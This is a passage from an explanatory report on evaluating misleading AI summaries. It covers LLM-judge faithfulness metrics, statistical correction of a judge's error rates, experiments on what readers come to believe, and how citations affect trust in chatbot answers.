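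The average verdict matched the labels better than the lowest verdict did for all five judges on two benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two. The gaps were modest. With the largest judge, the correlation with the labels on HaluEval, the biggest benchmark, was 0.47 for the average and 0.39 for the lowest verdict.

Errors by the judges could produce this pattern, since one false alarm can change the lowest verdict but barely moves the average. The researchers therefore had a person label 492 sentences, and concluded that the judges were accurate enough for the comparison to hold. They also reviewed summaries labeled "faithful" in which all five judges had flagged the same sentence. The reviewer confirmed that 61 of 78 such sentences were unfaithful.

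The HaluEval result is harder to interpret because Zhang and colleagues treat the dataset's labels as human, while Ding and colleagues list ChatGPT as the annotator. If Ding and colleagues are right, this result, the clearest in the study, is poor evidence about human judgments. AggreFact-Other, a collection of summaries from outside CNN and the Daily Mail, would then provide better evidence. The average also did best there for all five judges, but the uncertainty was larger.

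If annotators do average, a metric that averages will agree with them more often than a stricter one and so look better. Even careful labels would not solve the problem of omissions. The source supports every word of the migraine excerpt, so an annotator who follows the standard definition has to label it faithful, and a metric that flagged it would be marked wrong.

### Correcting for a judge's errors

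A judge that misses many misleading outputs can still report a rate close to the true one if its false flags offset its misses. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 outputs are misleading. The judge catches only 50 of them and wrongly flags 45 (5 per cent) of the other 900. It therefore reports 95 misleading outputs, or 9.5 per cent, close to the true rate of 10 per cent, although 47 per cent of its flags are false.

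The standard correction comes from medical screening, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978. It uses the judge's sensitivity *s*, which is another name for recall, and its specificity *c*, the share of sound outputs that it correctly passes. If θ is the true rate, the reported rate *r* is the sum of the correct flags and the false ones:

*r* = *s*θ + (1 − *c*)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (*r* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1)

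In the example, this is (0.095 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.50 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.045 / 0.45, which recovers the true rate of 10 per cent. The calculation does not identify which outputs are misleading, so an editor would still have the same unreliable list.

In practice nobody knows *s* and *c* exactly. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating them from a calibration set, a sample that people have labelled and the judge has scored. The sample needs enough misleading outputs to estimate sensitivity and enough sound ones to estimate specificity. When most outputs are sound, small errors in specificity can change the corrected rate a lot. With 100 sound outputs in the calibration set, an estimate of 0.95 is compatible with true values from about 0.91 to 0.99. The corrected rate in the example could be anywhere from about 1 to 17 per cent, even if the sensitivity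 were known exactly.

The formula can also give impossible answers. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that the corrected rate becomes negative when the reported rate is below the false-alarm rate. In the example, a reported rate of 4 per cent would give a corrected rate of about −2 per cent. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the estimate becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because the denominator is close to zero. The paper also considers PPI++, which starts from the rate in the human-labelled sample and uses the judge's verdicts only to reduce the uncertainty. PPI++ needs human labels for every model under evaluation, whereas the older correction can reuse one calibration set if the judge makes the same errors on each model's outputs.

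That condition often goes untested. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to 65,704 pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers, to estimate how often two reviewers made similar points. The calibration set contained no pairs in which both reviewers were human. The researchers acknowledge that they had to assume the judge's error rates were the same for those pairs as for the pairs in the set.

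A low reported rate may also mean only that the judge misses many problems. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for AI agents that handle transactions. The judge recognised only about a fifth of the known defect patterns, and it flagged nothing in one set of conversations. The paper concludes that a rate of zero from such a judge sets no upper bound on the true rate unless people check the conversations independently.

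Some of a judge's errors may arise when it turns an assessment into a score. Haldar and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict experts' ratings from the judges' internal activations. On ratings of consistency, the classifier for Qwen 3.5 agreed with the experts better than the model's reported score did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.694 against 0.532). The classifier for Gemma 3 agreed with them less well than the reported score (0.557 against 0.639), so these classifiers are not yet a dependable substitute for a judge's score.

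For text like the migraine excerpt, the correction may be impossible. There is no reason to expect an entailment metric to flag a misleading excerpt more often than a sound one. If it flags 5 per cent of each, *s* is 0.05 and *c* is 0.95, so the denominator is zero. The flags then contain no information about the true rate, and no amount of calibration data could recover it from them.

### Misleading text that nobody planted

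None of these tests measured that sensitivity on real text that misleads even though the source supports every sentence. BUMP's errors are false statements written by crowdworkers, and the added image details are also false. Coverage-Trace does test omissions, but the researchers created them by rule, and nobody established that they would mislead a reader. The evidence that faithfulness metrics miss this kind of text therefore comes from edited examples and from reasoning about how the metrics work.

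In the simplest cases, that argument is strong enough without an experiment. If every sentence in a summary scores close to 1, the average will still be close to 1 after someone deletes a caveat. The argument is less conclusive for LLM judges, which read the whole source and could detect a missing caveat even when their instructions cover only unsupported claims. Finding out how often they do so would require an experiment.

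A good first test would be to run the metrics on the neutral and slanted JANUS summaries of each scenario and see whether the scores differ. These summaries rarely omit a fact, so the test would cover slanted wording better than omission. To test for omission, researchers could collect AI summaries that experts had marked as misleading, discard any that contain a false sentence, and pair each of the rest with a version that restores the missing fact. A useful metric would score the restored version higher.

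## Studies of what readers conclude

Comparing a summary with its source can show that a caveat is missing, but not whether anyone was misled. To find that out, researchers have to give people the summary and ask what they believe after reading it.

### A test of readers' beliefs

Suppose researchers recruit 200 people with migraine. They randomly assign half to read the full migraine passage and half to read the excerpt, which leaves out that the benefit disappeared. Everyone then answers the same question: would the benefit last for at least a month after someone stopped taking the drug? The options are "yes", "no" and "I can't tell". The source rules out "yes", so each "yes" counts as a belief that the source does not support. If 61 of the excerpt's readers and 12 of the source's readers choose it, then

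added false belief = 0.61 − 0.12 = 0.49

These figures are invented. With groups of this size, the 95 per cent confidence interval would be about 0.38 to 0.60. An entailment metric would score the excerpt near 1 regardless of how these people answered.

A full test would cover several beliefs, including true ones, because people may still learn more from a flawed summary than from a long source they only skim. It would also begin with an open question, such as what readers would tell a friend about the drug, because a direct question about the weeks after treatment could prompt them to notice that the excerpt doesn't mention those weeks.

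None of the studies below uses this whole design with an AI summary and its source, but several use parts of it.

### How people read general claims

Peters and Chin-Yee, who had counted how often models broaden claims in summaries, and three other researchers tested how people interpret such claims. In *Generics in science communication*, 432 people rated 18 one-sentence conclusions from recent psychology and medical papers. The researchers classed the 192 people with at most an undergraduate degree as laypeople and the 240 with a graduate or professional degree as experts. They also put the questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, running each model 50 times.

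Each participant saw six conclusions written as generics, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", six in the past tense, and six hedged with "might" or "the study suggests". The wording of each conclusion varied at random between participants. Participants rated each conclusion on five-point scales for how widely it applied (from "only to the people studied" to "all people"), how credible it was, and how likely they were to read more about it, share it or use it.

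The table shows how far each group's average ratings were from those of laypeople, in points on the five-point scale. The past-tense column adds two of the paper's estimates, one for the group and one for its reaction to the change of tense.

| Group | How widely generics apply | How widely past-tense claims apply | Credibility of generics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists (136) | −0.32 | −0.81 | −0.22 |
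| Biomedical researchers (65) | −0.48 | −0.72 | −0.24 |
| Other scientists (20) | −0.23 | −0.66 | −0.12 |
| Other experts (19) | +0.04 | +0.12 | 0.00 |
| ChatGPT-5 (50 runs) | +0.25 | +0.45 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (50 runs) | +0.53 | +0.81 | +0.69 |

Laypeople took generic claims to apply more widely than psychologists and biomedical researchers did, and found them more credible. Both chatbots gave even higher ratings. The two smallest groups of experts, with 20 and 19 people, did not differ significantly from laypeople in their ratings of generic claims. The conclusions they rated all came from psychology and biomedicine, so knowing the field may matter more than having a graduate degree, but these groups are too small to be sure.

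Across all groups, changing a generic claim to the past tense lowered ratings of how widely it applied by 0.36 points. Psychologists lowered their ratings more than laypeople did, so the gap between the two groups grew from 0.32 to 0.81 points, which is larger than the average effect of the wording. A summary that keeps its source's past tense may still lead lay readers to a broader conclusion than a specialist would draw.

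The researchers had no correct answer for how widely each conclusion applies, so these ratings do not measure how many false beliefs readers held. Many trials support the claim about statins, for example, so a high rating for it may be right. Readers could also have given a high rating because the sentence makes a broad claim, rather than because they accept it.

### What the comparison group adds

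Readers misread accurate texts too. If researchers showed people only an AI summary, they would blame the model even for misunderstandings that the source would also have caused. They can correct for this by also testing people who read the source and subtracting the false beliefs those readers form. In the migraine example, the 12 source readers who answered "yes" had misread a faithful text, so only the other 49 points count against the excerpt.

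Prior beliefs cause a similar problem. Someone who already thinks that migraine drugs have lasting effects may answer "yes" whatever the text says. Random assignment should spread such people about evenly between the groups, so their beliefs mostly cancel out when one group's result is subtracted from the other's. A third group that reads neither text would show what people believed beforehand. If 45 per cent of that group answered "yes", the source would have corrected a common mistake and the excerpt would have made it worse. The generics study did not measure how familiar participants were with the findings, so it can't separate the effect of wording from what the experts already knew.

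Whether an omission misleads readers also depends partly on their prior beliefs, because they fill the gap with whatever they assume is normal. An average can therefore hide large differences between readers. If a summary misled 60 per cent of patients and no statisticians, a sample with equal numbers of both would give an average of 30 per cent, which describes neither group. Researchers have to choose readers who resemble the summary's real audience and report results for each kind of reader separately.

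Comparing readers of a summary with readers of the original cannot reveal a fault that both texts share. If a medical abstract exaggerates a trial's results and a model summarises it faithfully, both groups may form the same false belief, and the study will find no difference between them. That result correctly reflects the summary's faithfulness to the abstract, but the summary still misleads. To detect this, researchers have to compare both groups' beliefs with the trial's actual results.

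### Effect per view and number of views

A text that misleads only a small share of its readers can still do a lot of harm if enough people read it. In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) measured both the effect of content on its readers and the number of people it reached. They estimated how 13,206 vaccine-related links on Facebook affected people's willingness to be vaccinated against Covid-19. They combined experiments on 18,725 people with crowdsourced judgements and machine learning to estimate the effects of far more links than they could test directly.

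The researchers compared misinformation that fact-checkers had flagged with unflagged stories that encouraged doubt about the vaccine. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* gives the example of a factual article about the rare death of a young, healthy person after vaccination. According to MIT Sloan (2024), the unflagged content was less persuasive but much more widely seen. Its total impact was 46 times that of the flagged misinformation.

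The total is a product:

total effect = number of views × average effect per view

Flagged misinformation had the larger effect per view, so the unflagged stories must have had more than 46 times as many views. If one view of a flagged post discouraged people twice as much as one view of an unflagged story, for instance, the unflagged stories would have had 92 times as many views.

The 46-fold figure measures discouragement, which can occur without misunderstanding. One reader of the article about the death might wrongly conclude that the vaccine often kills healthy people, a belief the article doesn't support. Another might understand that the case is rare and still feel more anxious. "Unflagged" means only that fact-checkers had not marked a story as false, so some of these stories may have contained errors.

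People wrote these stories, but the arithmetic also applies to AI summaries. If a summary above search results gives 1 per cent of its 5 million readers a false belief, it misleads 50,000 people. A fabricated quotation that fools half of its 2,000 readers misleads 1,000. An audit that ranked errors only by severity would put the fabricated quotation first.

### Citations and trust

Citations are supposed to help readers correct a false impression by opening the source, but they also make an answer seem more trustworthy to people who never check them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own choice. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences. Participants saw zero, one or five citations and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants got citations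 from a web search for pages relevant to the answer, and others got citations picked at random from earlier participants' questions.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones.

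The paper's abstract states that trust increased even when the citations were random. The two estimates imply that this increase was only about 0.13 points. The paper reports no direct test of this difference, and with roughly 900 to 1,000 ratings in each group, it could easily be due to chance.

Participants checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8 per cent). Checking meant moving the mouse over a citation's number to see its web address, and 83 of the 197 people who saw citations (42 per cent) did this at least once. Answers that people checked had lower trust ratings, as Ding and colleagues had expected on the theory that people monitor what they don't trust. This is only a correlation, so doubt may have led people to check, or the addresses may have made them doubtful. When people checked random citations, their average trust was 7.55, not significantly different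 from trust in answers with no citations. They also didn't give significantly lower ratings to the chatbot's later answers.

In a much larger experiment, Li and Aral (2025, *Human Trust in AI Search*) also found that bad references can raise trust. They showed search answers to 4,927 people representative of American adults. Reference links increased trust in the answer and willingness to share it, and they did so equally whether they were valid or were broken, invented or otherwise invalid. Unlike Ding and colleagues, Li and Aral chose the questions, so the answers did not vary with what each participant asked.

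Both experiments used faulty citations that a careful reader could often spot from the address or by clicking the link. When a model cites a real page on the right subject that doesn't support its claim, a reader has to open the page and find the relevant passage to notice the problem. Seo and colleagues found many citations of this kind in CiteTrace, and readers probably catch even fewer of these than of the ones in the experiments.

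People may also overstate how often they would check. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* on a British survey by Ipsos for AOP, a publishers' association. In the survey, 26 per cent of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response. The figure was 34 per cent for a Google search with an AI summary. Respondents were predicting whether they would click a link, which takes more effort than moving a mouse over a number.

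### Who loses trust when a summary is wrong

In a BBC audience survey from October 2025, 42 per cent of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors, according to the EBU. Just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries, as did almost half of those under 35.

The 42 per cent figure is a stated intention, and people often don't do what they say they will. The survey question also describes a reader who knows about the error, whereas false framing is hard to notice. Someone who believed ChatGPT's misleading figure about the extreme weather of 2024 would have no reason to trust VRT, the Belgian broadcaster that put the question to ChatGPT, any less.

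To measure the loss of trust, researchers could randomly show people either an accurate AI summary of an outlet's story or one with an error, and tell only some of those who saw the error about it. They could then record how often each group visited the outlet's website over the next few weeks. Comparing the people who weren't told with those who saw the accurate summary would show whether the error affects trust when nobody points it out.

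### Can a model stand in for readers?

Testing people is slow and expensive, so a model that could predict their conclusions would be useful. Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, tested whether one could, using 2,216 public messages that fact-checkers had examined. One post used accurate poverty figures for the Trump and Biden presidencies to encourage readers to conclude that Trump's policies had reduced poverty and Biden's had increased it, but it said too little about the pandemic and temporary relief programmes.

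Five models received each claim with a short description of who made it, when, where and in what context, but not the images or the fact-checkers' evidence. They had to state what a reader would probably conclude and identify the mechanism by which the message misled. The first column of figures shows how often the conclusion a model gave fully matched the reference. The other columns show F1 scores for identifying the mechanism, first averaged over all seven categories and then for three of them.

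| Model | Conclusion matched | Mechanism, macro-F1 | Omission | Displaced context | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 97% | 0.520 | 0.463 | 0.508 | 0.647 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 0.383 | 0.276 | 0.350 | 0.586 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 0.333 | 0.394 | 0.523 | 0.480 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 91% | 0.206 | 0.090 | 0.284 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84% | 0.170 | 0.275 | 0.123 | 0.341 |

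The models were much better at stating the conclusion readers would likely draw than at explaining how the message led to it. Yi concludes that the mechanism is especially hard to identify when it depends on omitted or displaced information. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fit this description fairly well, but DeepSeek recognised displaced context better than exaggeration, and omission was one of Qwen's better categories. The weakness may also matter less for AI summaries, because an evaluator can usually give the model the source, which contains the missing fact.

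The high scores in the first column are weaker evidence than they look, because no readers took part. GPT-5.6 Sol extracted the evidence for the dataset, a model drafted the reference conclusions, and people checked them. A match therefore shows only that a model's conclusion agrees with one a human checker found reasonable, and readers may conclude something else. In many cases the likely conclusion may also be close to the claim itself, which every model could see.

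Models have been more credulous than people where researchers have compared the two. Both chatbots in the generics study rated scientific claims as more credible and more widely applicable than laypeople did. When choosing how to report a finding, ChatGPT-5 used a plain generic statement such as "XYZ is an effective treatment" in 52 per cent of runs. Only 6 per cent of the people chose that wording, while 64 per cent preferred "This study suggests", which DeepSeek chose 56 per cent of the time.

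*Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) compares how models and people respond to "spin", reporting that makes a trial's results look better than they are. Spin in the abstracts of cancer trials influenced how models interpreted the results more than it influenced clinicians and medical researchers. But the models could detect the spin accurately when asked to. A model simulating a reader might therefore overestimate how many people a text misleads, even though the same model might correctly identify the problem when asked to judge the text.

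Running one model 50 times also doesn't reproduce the variety among 50 people, who differ in what they know and how carefully they read. A model seems better suited to proposing beliefs that a text might encourage than to estimating how many readers will hold them. The method of Allen and colleagues suggests that researchers could get such estimates without testing every text on people, by basing predictions on real readers' responses. For summaries like the migraine excerpt, researchers could have a model list what patients might conclude, test that list on several hundred patients, and train a predictor on their answers. They would then have to check its predictions against the answers of new patients reading new summaries.
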